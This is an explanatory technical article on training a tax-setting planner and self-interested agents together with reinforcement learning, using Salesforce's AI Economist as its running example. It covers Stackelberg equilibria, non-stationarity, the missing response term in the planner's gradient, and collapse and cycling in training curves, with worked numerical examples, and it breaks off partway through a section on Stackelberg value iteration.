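# Training a planner and self-interested agents together with reinforcement learning: why it is unstable and how it is stabilised

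## What are the planner and the agents, and how are they trained?

In nested reinforcement learning, one learner, the planner, sets rules, and other learners, the agents, act under them. The planner earns reward for a collective outcome, such as the welfare of a simulated economy. The agents are self-interested, so each maximises its own reward given the planner's rules. (Economists and game theorists also call the planner the leader, principal or designer, and the agents followers.) The usual example is taxation. When the planner raises the top tax rate, it changes how much the agents gain from working. They then change how much they work, which changes the economy the planner is taxing.

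The running example is the AI Economist, a tax-design system that a team at Salesforce Research developed between 2020 and 2022. Zheng, Trott and colleagues introduced it in *The AI Economist* (2020). One neural network sets income tax rates in a small simulated economy, while simulated workers learn to earn a living under those rates. Later work has reused both the simulated economy and the two-level structure.

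### Terms from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each time step, a learner observes part of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward. Its policy, written π(a | o), gives the probability of each action a after an observation o. In the AI Economist, a neural network with weights θ computes these probabilities. The return is the sum of rewards from a given moment to the end of the episode (one complete run of the simulation), with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. The AI Economist uses γ = 0.998, so a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 13.5 per cent as much as an immediate one. A value function gives the return a learner can expect from a given state if it follows a given policy from then on.

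A policy gradient is the direction in which to move the weights so that the expected return rises. Learning algorithms estimate it from sampled experience:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t G_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)\Big]$$

Here J is the expected return and G_t is the return that followed action a_t. Actions followed by high returns become more probable. The estimate requires only samples from the economy, not its equations, but the samples are noisy.

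Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI researchers published in 2017, is a policy-gradient method that limits how far one update can move the policy. It compares how well each action turned out with what the value function predicted, then takes several gradient steps on the same batch of experience. Once the new policy makes an action much more or much less likely than the old policy did (20 per cent is a common threshold), moving further in that direction no longer improves the objective. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) trained the planner and all the agents with PPO.

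A Markov game is the standard model for several learners in one environment. It has a set of states, a set of actions for each learner, a rule giving the probability of each next state from the current state and everyone's actions, and a separate reward for each learner. With only one learner, it is a Markov decision process, the model used in ordinary reinforcement learning. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) attributes the whole difficulty of the multi-agent case to replacing the single action with a tuple of actions and the single reward with a vector of rewards. Each learner's value function then depends on every learner's policy, and there is no longer a single number to optimise. A planner can be added to the game as another learner whose actions change the others' rewards.

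### The two-level objective

Write π_p for the planner's policy, π_i for the policy of agent i, and π_−i for the policies of all the other agents. With W for expected welfare and U_i for agent i's expected return, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi_p}\; W(\pi_p, \pi^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi_i^* \in \arg\max_{\pi_i}\, U_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}^*;\, \pi_p) \;\text{ for every agent } i$$

The constraint requires every agent's policy to be a best response, meaning that it maximises the agent's own reward given the planner's rules and the other agents' behaviour. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022, journal version) describes the planner's problem in these terms, with planner learning as the outer level and agent learning as the inner one.

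Without the constraint, the problem is much easier to solve, but the solution is useless. Agents that never adjusted would keep building houses at a tax rate of 100 per cent, so a planner could equalise incomes without lowering productivity. In the 2020 simulation, where the agents did learn, full redistribution brought almost perfect equality but very low productivity. Zheng and colleagues therefore saw little point in training a planner against fixed agents.

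The same structure appears outside taxation. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (Wei, Han and Fu, 2026) studies a leader that pays followers extra for particular actions and subtracts the cost of those payments from its own objective. Examples include a ride-sharing platform that rewards early booking and an electricity company that cuts prices at certain hours to flatten peak demand. The followers in these problems do not affect one another, so the constraint splits into separate single-learner problems. The constraint does not split this way in the AI Economist, because its agents trade and compete for resources, so each agent's best response depends on what the others do.

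The planner can also be a principal that offers contracts to agents. In *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025), the principal learns what share of the rewards to pay out, and agents can reject any contract with a negative expected return. In *LLM Economist* (2025), a language model proposes the tax schedule and language-model workers choose how much to work. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) tests a new kind of planner in the AI Economist's environment, with agents that keep learning.

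### Nash and Stackelberg equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which no learner can gain by changing only its own policy. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one learner moves first. Here the planner commits to the policy that gives it the highest payoff once the agents have best-responded to it. The two equilibria can differ a good deal, as a small example from Garrido-Merchán shows. In each cell below, the planner's payoff comes first and the agent's second.

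| | Agent plays left | Agent plays right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planner plays top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Planner plays bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If both choose at the same time, the planner plays top because it gives the planner a higher payoff in either column. The agent's best reply is left, so top-left is the only Nash equilibrium, and the planner's payoff there is 2.

Now suppose the planner commits first and the agent sees the commitment. If the planner commits to bottom, the agent prefers right and the planner earns 3. The planner can earn more by committing to play top with probability p. The agent then gets p from left and 1 − p from right, so it chooses right whenever p is below ½, and the planner earns 3 + p. At p = ½ the agent is indifferent, and if it still chooses right, the planner earns 3.5. This is 1.5 more than the planner earned without commitment, with the same payoff table.

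The planner gets 3.5 at p = ½ only if the agent breaks the tie in the planner's favour. Wei and colleagues call the outcome a strong Stackelberg equilibrium when followers break ties in the leader's favour, and a weak one when they break ties against it. In the example, an unfavourable tie-break at p = ½ would leave the planner with 1.5, so a cautious planner would stay slightly below ½ and collect slightly less than 3.5. The planner's payoff drops sharply right next to the best policy, which makes that policy hard for a noisy learning algorithm to target.

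*Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a stricter solution, subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the principal's choice must be optimal from every state onwards, not only from the start. The principal can therefore credibly promise only what will still be in its interest when the time comes to act, so it can end up with less than a Stackelberg leader would get.

The Stackelberg equilibrium is the natural target for tax design because a government wants to know how people will behave after they have adjusted to the tax. In 2020, Zheng and colleagues wrote cautiously that their problem "has the flavor of a Stackelberg game", and that computing equilibria in an environment as complex as theirs was not yet feasible.

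### Gather-Trade-Build

The AI Economist's main test environment is a two-dimensional grid world called Gather-Trade-Build (Gather-and-Build in the 2020 paper). Agents walk around, collect wood and stone, trade them for coins, and build houses. A house uses up one unit of wood and one of stone and pays its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on the builder's skill, which stays fixed for the whole episode. Zheng and colleagues give these settings for the 2021 experiments:

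| Setting | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Agents | 4 (on a 25 × 25 grid) or 10 (on a 40 × 40 grid) |
| Episode | 1,000 time steps |
| Tax periods | 10 per episode, 100 steps each |
| Tax brackets | 7, each with a rate from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 5 points |
| Labour cost per action | move 0.21, gather 0.21, trade 0.05, build 2.1 |

All the agents share one policy network, but they behave differently because each observes its own skill, possessions and surroundings. Agents with low building skill learn to gather and sell materials, while those with high building skill learn to buy materials and build.

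At the start of each tax period, the planner picks a marginal rate for every bracket. It can see the market and what each agent owns, but not how skilled the agent is. The bracket boundaries copy the US federal schedule for 2018, with one coin standing for 1,000 dollars, so the first three brackets end at 9.7, 39.475 and 84.2 coins. Under the federal rates of 10, 12 and 22 per cent for those brackets, an agent that earned 50 coins in a period would owe about 6.9 coins. When the period ends, the simulation collects the tax and shares the revenue equally among all agents.

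An agent's utility at time t is

$$u = \frac{C^{0.77} - 1}{0.77} - L$$

where C is the agent's stock of coins and L is all the labour it has done so far. The first term is concave: each extra coin adds less than the one before. Labour, by contrast, costs the same per unit however much the agent has already done. The reward at each step is the change in utility since the step before.

The planner's tax rates directly change the agents' rewards. With these settings, suppose an agent in the four-agent economy has 100 coins and earns 10 per house. Without tax, those 10 coins add about 3.4 to its utility. The labour of building reduces its utility by 2.1, and gathering the two materials reduces it by at least 0.42 more, so the house is worth building if the materials are close by. At a tax rate of 50 per cent, the agent pays 5 coins in tax and gets 1.25 back as its quarter of the revenue. The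 6.25 coins it keeps add only about 2.15 to its utility, which is less than the total reduction of at least 2.52 from labour, so the agent does better to stand still.

The planner's reward is the change in social welfare, for which the experiments use two measures. One multiplies equality by productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins the agents hold, and equality is

$$\text{eq} = 1 - \frac{N}{N-1}\,\text{gini}$$

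where N is the number of agents and the Gini index is a standard measure of inequality. Equality is 1 when everyone has the same and 0 when one agent has everything. Four agents with 10, 20, 30 and 40 coins have an equality of 0.67 and a product of about 67. Four agents with 20 coins each have a product of 80, so this planner would give up a fifth of the economy's output to get there.

The other measure is a weighted sum of the agents' utilities, with weights inversely proportional to income so that the poorest count most. It accounts for the agents' labour, which the product of equality and productivity leaves out. If the planner maximises that product, exhausting the agents lowers its reward only when they stop producing because extra coins are no longer worth the effort.

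### Three training schedules

The two-level formula defines a goal but not the order in which the learners update. The most literal reading is a nested schedule, in which the agents train to convergence under the planner's current policy, the planner makes one update based on their converged behaviour, and the agents train to convergence again. Garrido-Merchán treats this nesting as what a Stackelberg equilibrium means in reinforcement learning. The schedule takes a lot of computation because every planner update requires a complete training run for the agents.

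One compromise is to train in alternating blocks, where one side stays frozen while the other learns, and then they swap. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a 2025 system by Mi and colleagues that does this with a government and up to 1,000 households. The households train until they are close to a best response, and then the government trains against the frozen households. The two sides can also learn by different methods and at different intervals. In *CoNav-UAV* (2026), a drone-navigation system, the leader is a frozen vision-language model that adapts after every episode by drawing on written guidelines in its memory, while the follower is fine-tuned only once per round of episodes.

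Under simultaneous training, the planner and the agents both update in every training iteration. The AI Economist is trained this way, although its objective is nested. In the 2020 paper, Zheng and colleagues call the agents' learning the "inner loop" and the planner's learning the "outer loop", but they state that these terms are "not meant to imply any nested training structure".

The 2021 version of the algorithm runs 30 copies of the economy in parallel for 200 steps under the current policies. It stores the agents' and the planner's experience separately, updates both networks, discards the data and starts the next 200 steps. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so both sides' policies change several times within each episode. Zheng and colleagues gave the agents' network 40 gradient updates per iteration and the planner's 4, and set the agents' learning rate three times as high. They also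 added staged training and entropy bonuses to keep the process stable.

The choice of schedule can change which solution the learners move towards, as well as how long they take. Garrido-Merchán points out that running both loops at the same rate amounts to playing the simultaneous-move game, whose solution differs from the Stackelberg one. In the small example above, the two solutions differ as 2 differs from 3.5.

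The AI Economist falls in between, because its agents can see the current tax rates before they decide how to work. When the planner tries a new rate, its reward already reflects how the current agents respond to that rate, much as the planner in the example earned 3 by playing bottom where its move could be seen. A simultaneous update leaves out the slower change in the agents' policies as they train further under the new taxes.

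## Why does each learner face a moving target?

Algorithms for a single learner assume that the environment has fixed rules. The same action in the same state must always have the same chances of leading to each next state, and the same expected reward. When a planner and several agents train together, much of each learner's environment consists of the other learners, and their behaviour changes with every update. Researchers call this non-stationarity or, as *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) also terms it, the moving target problem. (MARL stands for multi-agent reinforcement learning.)

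### How one update changes the other learners' problems

Suppose that everyone except agent i stops learning. Garrido-Merchán shows that agent i then faces an ordinary Markov decision process, with these transition probabilities and expected rewards:

$$T_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \Big[\prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j(a_j \mid s)\Big]\, T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i})$$

$$R_i^{\pi_{-i}}(s, a_i) = \mathbb{E}_{a_{-i} \sim \pi_{-i},\, s'}\big[R_i(s, a_i, a_{-i}, s')\big]$$

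T without a subscript is the simulation's own rule for the next state, and the planner is one of the learners j. Both formulas average the simulation's rules over the other learners' likely actions. The best policy in this process is agent i's best response. Because both formulas depend on the others' policies, an update to any of those policies changes agent i's process and often its best policy, even though the simulation's code stays the same.

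An agent that walks towards a patch of stone gets it 80 per cent of the time if another agent gets there first the other 20 per cent. If the other agent learns to get there first 70 per cent of the time, the same walk succeeds only 30 per cent of the time. The planner's updates affect the agent mainly by changing its reward. The house that was worth building without tax, for example, was no longer worth building at a tax rate of 50 per cent. An agent's expected return can therefore change while its own policy stays the same, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) concludes that the convergence guarantees of single-learner algorithms no longer hold.

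Freezing the other agents' policies restores an ordinary decision process for agent i only if their actions depend on nothing hidden from it. The networks in the AI Economist keep a memory of past observations, so another agent's next action can depend on something agent i cannot see. Two situations can then look identical to agent i but turn out differently. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* adds that non-stationarity is more pronounced when agents know less about each other's policies.

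Deep reinforcement learning has a moving target even with one learner. As Rawat explains, the algorithm trains the value function towards targets computed partly from that same function, so each gradient step also moves the targets. A common remedy is to compute the targets from a copy of the network that stays frozen for a while. This slows the drift a learner causes in its own targets, but the other learners keep changing the rewards and transitions.

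### A worker and a tax

One worker and one tax rate are enough to show most of what goes wrong. The worker supplies an amount of labour l, earns one coin per unit, and pays a share t in tax. Effort becomes more costly the more the worker does, so the worker's utility is

$$U = (1-t)\,l - \tfrac{1}{2}l^2$$

The derivative of the worker's reward with respect to l is 1 − t − l, so the worker's best response is l = 1 − t. At a tax of 20 per cent the worker should supply 0.8 units, and at 40 per cent 0.6 units. The planner's reward is the revenue, tl. Each learner's reward depends on the other's choice, so neither has a fixed function to maximise.

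Suppose the tax has been at 20 per cent for a long time and the worker has settled on supplying 0.8 units. The planner then doubles the rate to 40 per cent. Revenue rises from 0.16 to 0.32 at first, because the worker is still supplying 0.8 units, then falls to 0.24 once the worker cuts back to 0.6. The planner therefore receives different rewards for the same tax rate, depending on whether it measures revenue before or after the worker adjusts.

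### Estimates and data from old policies

The worker's value function is also out of date. It still predicts a utility of 0.32, but the most the worker can now get is 0.18. PPO subtracts this prediction from the utility the worker receives to get the advantage, which is −0.14 for the best response of 0.6 and −0.16 for the old habit of 0.8. Both advantages are negative, so the update makes whichever action the worker tried less likely. The 0.02 difference that the worker needs to detect is small compared with the 0.14 error that both share.

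An error that is the same for every action cancels out of the policy gradient on average, so here it adds noise without changing the expected direction. It no longer cancels when the value function is used to estimate later rewards, because different actions lead to different states and the estimates for those states can be wrong by different amounts. When the AI Economist updates its networks after the first 200 steps of an episode, it relies on the value function to estimate the rewards from the remaining 800. After discounting, the return from the first step includes 67 per cent of the estimate made at step 200. If the policies have changed since the value function learned that estimate, much of the return is out of date.

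*LLM-Driven Stationarity-Aware Expert Demonstrations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Mobile Systems* (2025) traces the bias to a learner's difficulty in telling whether its reward changed because of its own action or because the others changed. The worker, for example, kept to its usual 0.8 units, but its utility fell from 0.32 to 0.16. Measuring how much each agent's updates disturb every other agent's estimates would distinguish the two causes, but the computation required grows multiplicatively with the number of agents. The paper instead derives bounds for whole groups of agents.

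Stored experience is a more serious case, because an algorithm can go on learning from it long after the policies that produced it have gone. Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in Q-learning, a method that estimates the return from each action in each state and usually trains on a large memory of past experience. When each agent learned separately, that memory kept feeding it outcomes from encounters with policies the others had already abandoned. Their first remedy was to weight each stored outcome by

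$$w = \frac{\pi_{-i}^{\text{now}}(a_{-i} \mid s)}{\pi_{-i}^{\text{then}}(a_{-i} \mid s)}$$

If another agent took an action with probability 0.5 when it was recorded but would now take it with probability 0.1, the outcome is given a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. With three such agents, the weights multiply to 0.008. If the other agents have instead become more likely to take their recorded actions, the weight can become very large. This variation makes the estimates noisy.

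In the second remedy, Foerster and colleagues added a short "fingerprint" to each observation, enough to tell how old the data was. An agent's value function would be stationary if it took the other agents' policies as an input, because each set of policies would then have its own value. Those policies are neural networks, which are far too large to use as an input, so the fingerprint replaces them. Both methods made stored experience usable in tests on small battles in the video game StarCraft. All the agents in these tests shared one reward, so the tests did not include self-interested agents or a planner that changed the rewards.

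The AI Economist avoids most of this problem because it discards its data after each iteration, but its value functions still carry over what they learned earlier. Garrido-Merchán points out that a value function trained this way averages over a changing mix of the other learners' past behaviour, and that this average is not the value of any fixed game. A common response is to use a centralised critic, a value function that receives every learner's actions as input during training. This removes the averaging, but the learners' joint policy keeps changing.

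### Agents, planner and exploration

Agents can disturb one another's learning without a planner. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, one agent chooses a number x and receives xy, while the other chooses y and receives −xy. Both numbers start at 0.5, and each agent repeatedly follows its own gradient with a step size of 0.1. The agents circle the equilibrium at zero, and their distance from it grows from 0.707 to 0.907 in 50 steps. In Gather-Trade-Build, the agents affect each other through the market and the map. When one agent learns to build, it starts buying stone, and gathering stone becomes more profitable for the rest.

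The planner's updates affect every agent at once. In 2020 Zheng and colleagues described the agents as facing "a continuously changing reward function", so behaviour that was optimal can stop being optimal. A year later they contrasted this with AlphaGo and AlphaStar, DeepMind's systems for playing Go and StarCraft, whose reward functions stayed fixed during training. The planner's reward also shifts, because as the agents learn, the same tax schedule produces different incomes.

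Exploration adds to both. Learners must try actions other than their current best, and Zheng and colleagues wrote that mutual exploration makes the instability worse. One reason is that an agent can mistake another learner's experiments for randomness in the environment. Suppose the tax rate averages 50 per cent and the worker supplies 0.5 units, for a utility of 0.125. If the planner tries rates between 30 and 70 per cent and the worker cannot see them, the worker's utility varies between 0.025 and 0.225. Supplying 0.6 units would lower its average utility by only 0.005. The planner's experiments can therefore change the worker's utility by up to 20 times as much as the mistake the worker is trying to detect.

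The worker's exploration also makes it hard for the planner to judge a tax rate. At a tax of 50 per cent, a random change of 0.1 in labour changes revenue by 0.05, whereas setting the tax 10 points too high lowers revenue by only 0.01 once the worker has adapted.

Exploration can also change which action is best, and more data does not remove this effect. Garrido-Merchán gives a game in which two agents share one payoff. They get 10 if both choose the first action, 6 if both choose the second, and 4 if both choose the third. They lose 20 if one chooses the first and the other the second, and any other mismatch gives 0. Against a partner that is still choosing at random, the three actions earn −3.33, −4.67 and 1.33 on average. The third action therefore looks best, and once both agents have learned to play it, neither gains by switching alone, so they stay at 4 when they could get 10. Similarly,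 an agent that learns to work while the planner is still trying random taxes can learn a habit that suits the average of those taxes but none of the later ones.

### The missing response term

The planner could see through much of this if its gradient took account of how the worker will adapt. Write l*(t) for the worker's best response to a tax of t. By the chain rule, revenue changes with the tax at the rate

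$$\frac{d}{dt}\big[t\,l^*(t)\big] = l^*(t) + t\,\frac{dl^*}{dt} = (1-t) - t = 1 - 2t$$

The first term, l*(t), is the extra revenue the planner would collect if the worker kept working as before. The second is the revenue it loses because the worker cuts labour by one unit for each unit of tax. The economist Emmanuel Saez's theory of optimal taxation, which Zheng and colleagues used as a benchmark, similarly separates the mechanical effect of a tax change from its behavioural effect. The two terms cancel at the Stackelberg equilibrium, t = 0.5, where revenue reaches its maximum of 0.25.

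A planner that treats the worker's labour as fixed computes only the first term:

| Tax rate | Labour after adapting | Gradient with labour fixed | Gradient with the response | Revenue after adapting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.1875 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.1875 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.8 | 0.09 |

With labour held fixed, the planner's gradient with respect to the tax rate is positive as long as the worker does any work, so the tax climbs to 100 per cent and work stops. This is also the only Nash equilibrium. At a tax of 100 per cent, working is not worth the effort, and without labour no tax rate raises revenue. Both gradients are then zero, so gradient updates no longer change either learner's behaviour.

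The path to collapse depends on how fast each side learns. Let the planner learn at rate a and the worker at rate b, and write τ for training time. If both follow their own gradients at the same time, then

$$\frac{dt}{d\tau} = a\,l, \qquad \frac{dl}{d\tau} = b\,(1 - t - l)$$

Both variables move towards t = 1 and l = 0 as combinations of exponentials e^{rτ}, where r solves r² + br + ab = 0. The two solutions are

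$$r = \frac{-b \pm \sqrt{b^2 - 4ab}}{2}$$

Their real parts are always negative, so the collapse happens at any pair of rates. If a is greater than b/4, the number under the square root is negative and the system oscillates as it approaches the collapse.

If the planner and worker learn at equal rates, with the tax starting at zero and labour at 1, the tax reaches 100 per cent at τ = 1.21/b, while the worker is still supplying 0.55 units. Revenue is then 0.55, more than twice what any tax can raise once the worker has adapted, so anyone judging the planner by its current reward would see its best results just before revenue collapses. If nothing limits the variables, the tax overshoots to 130 per cent and labour then falls below zero before both settle. In a simulation that caps the tax at 100 per cent, the tax stays at the cap and labour declines towards zero without oscillating.

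Slowing the planner down removes the lag, but the tax still rises past its optimum because the planner never takes the worker's adaptation into account. At a = b/100 the worker's labour stays within about 1 per cent of its best response, so dt/dτ is very nearly a(1 − t), which is positive at every tax below 100 per cent. The tax passes the optimum of 50 per cent at about τ = 0.69/a, when revenue is 0.25. At about τ = 2.3/a it reaches 90 per cent and revenue is down to 0.09.

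Lag and the missing response are therefore separate faults that need separate remedies. In *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the leader and the follower are two parts of one learning system, and the leader learns more slowly so that the follower can keep up with its best response. In *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019) also slow the leader's learning, but they update the leader with the total derivative, which includes the follower's response. They stress that different learning speeds without the response term produce a different kind of learning.

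For a leader with parameters ψ and a follower with parameters φ, Garrido-Merchán writes the total derivative as

$$\frac{d u_1}{d\psi} = \nabla_\psi u_1 + \Big(\frac{d\phi^*}{d\psi}\Big)^{\!\top} \nabla_\phi u_1, \qquad \frac{d\phi^*}{d\psi} = -\big(\nabla^2_{\phi\phi} u_2\big)^{-1}\nabla^2_{\phi\psi} u_2$$

Here u₁ is the leader's objective, u₂ is the follower's, and φ* is the follower's best response. The second formula computes the response from the follower's objective alone. In the tax example both second derivatives are −1, so the response is −1, as before. For neural networks the first of these is a very large matrix, and inverting it to compute the term exactly takes a lot of computation. An approximation can still help. In the xy game above, if one agent anticipates a single gradient step by the other, their distance from equilibrium shrinks from 0.707 to 0.502 over the same 50 steps.

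In some problems, the leader can leave out the second term and still converge. *Learning in Stackelberg Mean Field Games* (Zeng, Evans and colleagues, 2025) proves convergence for a leader that uses only the partial gradient while a very large population of identical followers learns faster. The proof assumes "gradient alignment", meaning that the partial and full gradients always form an acute angle. With a single tax rate, the two must have the same sign. The tax example meets this requirement at rates below 50 per cent but not between 50 and 100 per cent, where the partial gradient is positive and the full gradient is negative. The condition can easily fail for taxes that discourage work, because the second term grows with the tax while the first shrinks.

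### Agents that respond to the rules

A planner that learns from samples can account for the worker's response without computing second derivatives if the worker sees the tax before choosing how much to work. Suppose the tax is 60 per cent, the worker supplies 0.4 units of work, and the planner tries 55 and 65 per cent. If the worker cannot see the change, revenue is 0.22 at the lower rate and 0.26 at the higher one, so the planner raises the tax. If the worker sees each rate and responds fully, revenue is 0.2475 at the lower rate and 0.2275 at the higher one, so the planner lowers the tax using the same algorithm.

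This works only as well as the worker has learned to respond. Let the worker's policy be

$$l = k(1-t) + \frac{1-k}{2}$$

At k = 1 this is the best response, and at k = 0 the worker supplies 0.5 units whatever the tax. The revenue that the planner measures is tl, and for k above 1/3 it is highest at t = (1 + k)/4k:

| Strength of response, k | Tax that looks best | Revenue the planner measures | Revenue after full adaptation |
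| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.253 | 0.246 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.281 | 0.1875 |
| 1/3 or less | 1 | 0.333 or more | 0 |

A worker that adapts slightly too slowly does little harm. At k = 0.5, however, the planner chooses a tax of 75 per cent and expects to collect 0.281, but collects only 0.1875 once the worker has fully adapted. At k = 1/3 and below, the planner again sets a tax of 100 per cent.

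In a real run the worker would keep learning while the tax changed. If it has seen only small variations in the tax, it can learn the right amount of labour for the current rate but still react too weakly when the rate changes. Labour then settles at 1 − t, while the planner measures a gradient of l − kt, so both stop changing at t = 1/(1 + k). For k = 0.5 the tax is 67 per cent and revenue is 0.222, which is better than in the table but still below 0.25.

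*Stackelberg Games for Learning Emergent Behaviors During Competitive Autocurricula* (2023) uses a similar compromise, in which the leader calculates the response term from the follower's objective and a constant λ weakens it. In the tax example, this gives a gradient of l − t/(1 + λ). The leader uses the full response at λ = 0 and ignores it when λ is very large. At λ = 1 the tax settles at 67 per cent, the same as with k = 0.5.

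Some methods deliberately let the other agents learn only a little between the leader's updates. *Oracles & Followers* (2022) contrasts this approach, called opponent shaping, with Stackelberg learning, which looks for a leader policy that performs well however much the others adapt. Tax design needs Stackelberg learning, so the order in which the planner and agents update also matters.

In practice, agents need to learn how to respond to whatever rules the planner sets. *A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents* (2026), where a leader sets incentives for how an AI agent (the follower) uses its resources, trains the follower with the leader's signal as an input. The follower then learns a "response surface", a different behaviour for each incentive. Without that input, it would learn one average behaviour for all of them. The agents in the AI Economist observe the current tax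 rates for the same reason, and early training on random taxes gives them experience of many rates.

An agent can see the current tax rates, but it can only predict the next period's rate from experience with the planner's past policy. Zheng and colleagues found that agents learned to shift income between tax periods to reduce their tax, and whether it pays to delay a sale depends on that next rate. When the planner changes how it sets later rates, agents adjust the timing of their income only after they have learned the new pattern. Until then, the planner's gradient does not include this adjustment.

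## What do unstable training curves look like, and what causes each pattern?

A training curve plots reward, welfare or another measure against the amount of training. When a planner and agents learn together, each learner's reward also depends on what the others have learned, so a rising or falling reward curve is a less reliable sign of progress or trouble than it is when one learner trains alone.

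### Collapse

In a collapse, training settles on a trivial outcome, such as agents that do no work. In the AI Economist, as Zheng and colleagues explain, many actions require labour but few earn income, so an agent that explores without guidance can "converge to doing nothing". For example, under their 2021 settings, an agent that walks for all 1,000 steps of an episode without earning anything loses 210 units of utility, while one that stands still loses none. The walker would need about 740 coins to make up the difference, equal to the income from 74 houses at the lowest building skill, before counting the labour of building them.

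An agent seldom completes the whole sequence of gathering materials and building a house by chance, so the policy gradient makes it stand still more often. It then becomes even less likely to complete the sequence.

The agents' reward curve can look healthy even when they learn only to stop moving. It starts far below zero because random movement lowers their reward, climbs as they move less, and levels off near zero. The planner's curve shows the problem more clearly, because welfare is almost zero when no one earns income.

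Random taxes have the same effect. An untrained planner that picks every rate equally often sets an average rate of 50 per cent, the point at which the house in the earlier example stopped being worth building. Zheng and colleagues (2020) found that such taxes penalise even actions that would be optimal under low rates. The problem was worst early in training, when agents had not yet learned how to earn.

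Firms can also shut an economy down. Curry, Trott and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Micro-Founded General Equilibrium Models with Many Agents Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained 100 consumers, 10 firms and a government, which is the planner, together. The consumers also work for the firms, which set prices and wages. If a firm's price is so high that nobody buys, a slightly lower price usually brings no customers either. The firm learns only from prices it currently tries, so when all of those are too high, its data don't show that a much lower price would be profitable, and it can remain stuck producing nothing.

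Some of the simulated economies had an export market, which bought up to a fixed quantity at any price above a minimum, so demand never vanished. Without exports, most runs ended with very low wages and little work, production or consumption. Higher wages no longer increased labour, and tax rates no longer affected welfare. One outcome had much higher welfare, labour and consumption, so training usually missed a better solution.

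More training would probably not have fixed the poor runs. When Curry and colleagues retrained one group at a time against the others, each group gained little, which is why they call the outcome a "bad" equilibrium. They also report that training collapsed "much more often" without a curriculum, but they give no counts, so the size of that benefit is unknown. Collapse can also happen without neural networks. Curry and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Sinitskaya and Tesfatsion in which a few consumers and firms learned using simple tables of values, and the economy could still shut down.

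A planner can also get stuck while the agents remain active. In *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026), one of the methods compared settled on a poor leader policy because its gradients exploded. The follower's reward included a steep penalty for entering one zone, which caused the explosion. The same method found better policies when the weight on that penalty was cut from 30 to 20. A plot of gradient size would distinguish this failure from an economic shutdown.

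### Cycles

In a cycle, each learner keeps reacting to what the other has just learned. Suppose a worker owes one coin in tax but pays two if an audit catches it evading, and each audit costs the planner a quarter of a coin. The worker cannot see in advance whether an audit will come. While audits are rare, the worker learns to evade. Evasion makes audits profitable, so the planner audits more, the worker returns to honesty, and the planner stops paying for audits. With audit probability p, evasion probability q and learning rates a and b, following both gradients gives

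$$\frac{dp}{d\tau} = a\big(2q - \tfrac14\big), \qquad \frac{dq}{d\tau} = b\,(1 - 2p)$$

Both probabilities stay constant only at p = ½ and q = ⅛. If they start nearby, they cycle around this point, with the audit probability lagging the evasion probability by a quarter of a cycle. One cycle takes π/√(ab) units of training time. Changing the learning rates changes the cycle's length but, unlike in the one-worker tax example, never makes the swings die away.

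Cycles can occur without sampling noise. Value iteration computes the value of each action exactly, as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, and repeats this until the values stop changing. With a single learner, each round multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor γ. *Zero-Sum Stochastic Stackelberg Games* (2022) proves the same for leader-follower games in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

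Tax design is a general-sum problem, in which the planner's and agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict, and the guarantee does not hold for such problems. In *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman (2005) constructed general-sum games in which the existing variants of value iteration cannot find an equilibrium with fixed policies and instead cycle through a sequence of policies. Garrido-Merchán notes that this can happen with only two agents taking turns in a game with two states. In such games, each player prefers to change its action when the other does. The only equilibrium with fixed policies requires random choices, and the right probabilities cannot be worked out from the action values, because two games can have identical values but different equilibria.

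It is unclear how common such cycling is. Zinkevich and colleagues found that value iteration reached a "cyclic equilibrium" in nearly all the Markov games they drew at random, but they count a policy that never changes as a cycle of length one. Their result therefore does not give the share of games in which the policy keeps changing.

A curve averaged over a long stretch of training can be flat while the taxes and the agents' behaviour are still cycling. *Combining No-regret and Q-learning* (2019) compares six learning algorithms on a game of this kind. All six converged on average, though not to the same values. The current policies of four of them kept cycling.

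### Stackelberg value iteration

Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Value Iteration for General-Sum Stackelberg Games*, analysed the case closest to a planner with one agent. In every state s the leader chooses an action a, and the follower sees it and chooses b. Neither randomises, and each always has a single best action. Their estimated values, Q¹ for the leader and Q² for the follower, change from round k to round k + 1 as follows:

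$$Q^1_{k+1}(s,a,b) = r^1(s,a,b) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a,b)\, \max_{a'} Q^1_k\big(s', a', b_k(s',a')\big)$$

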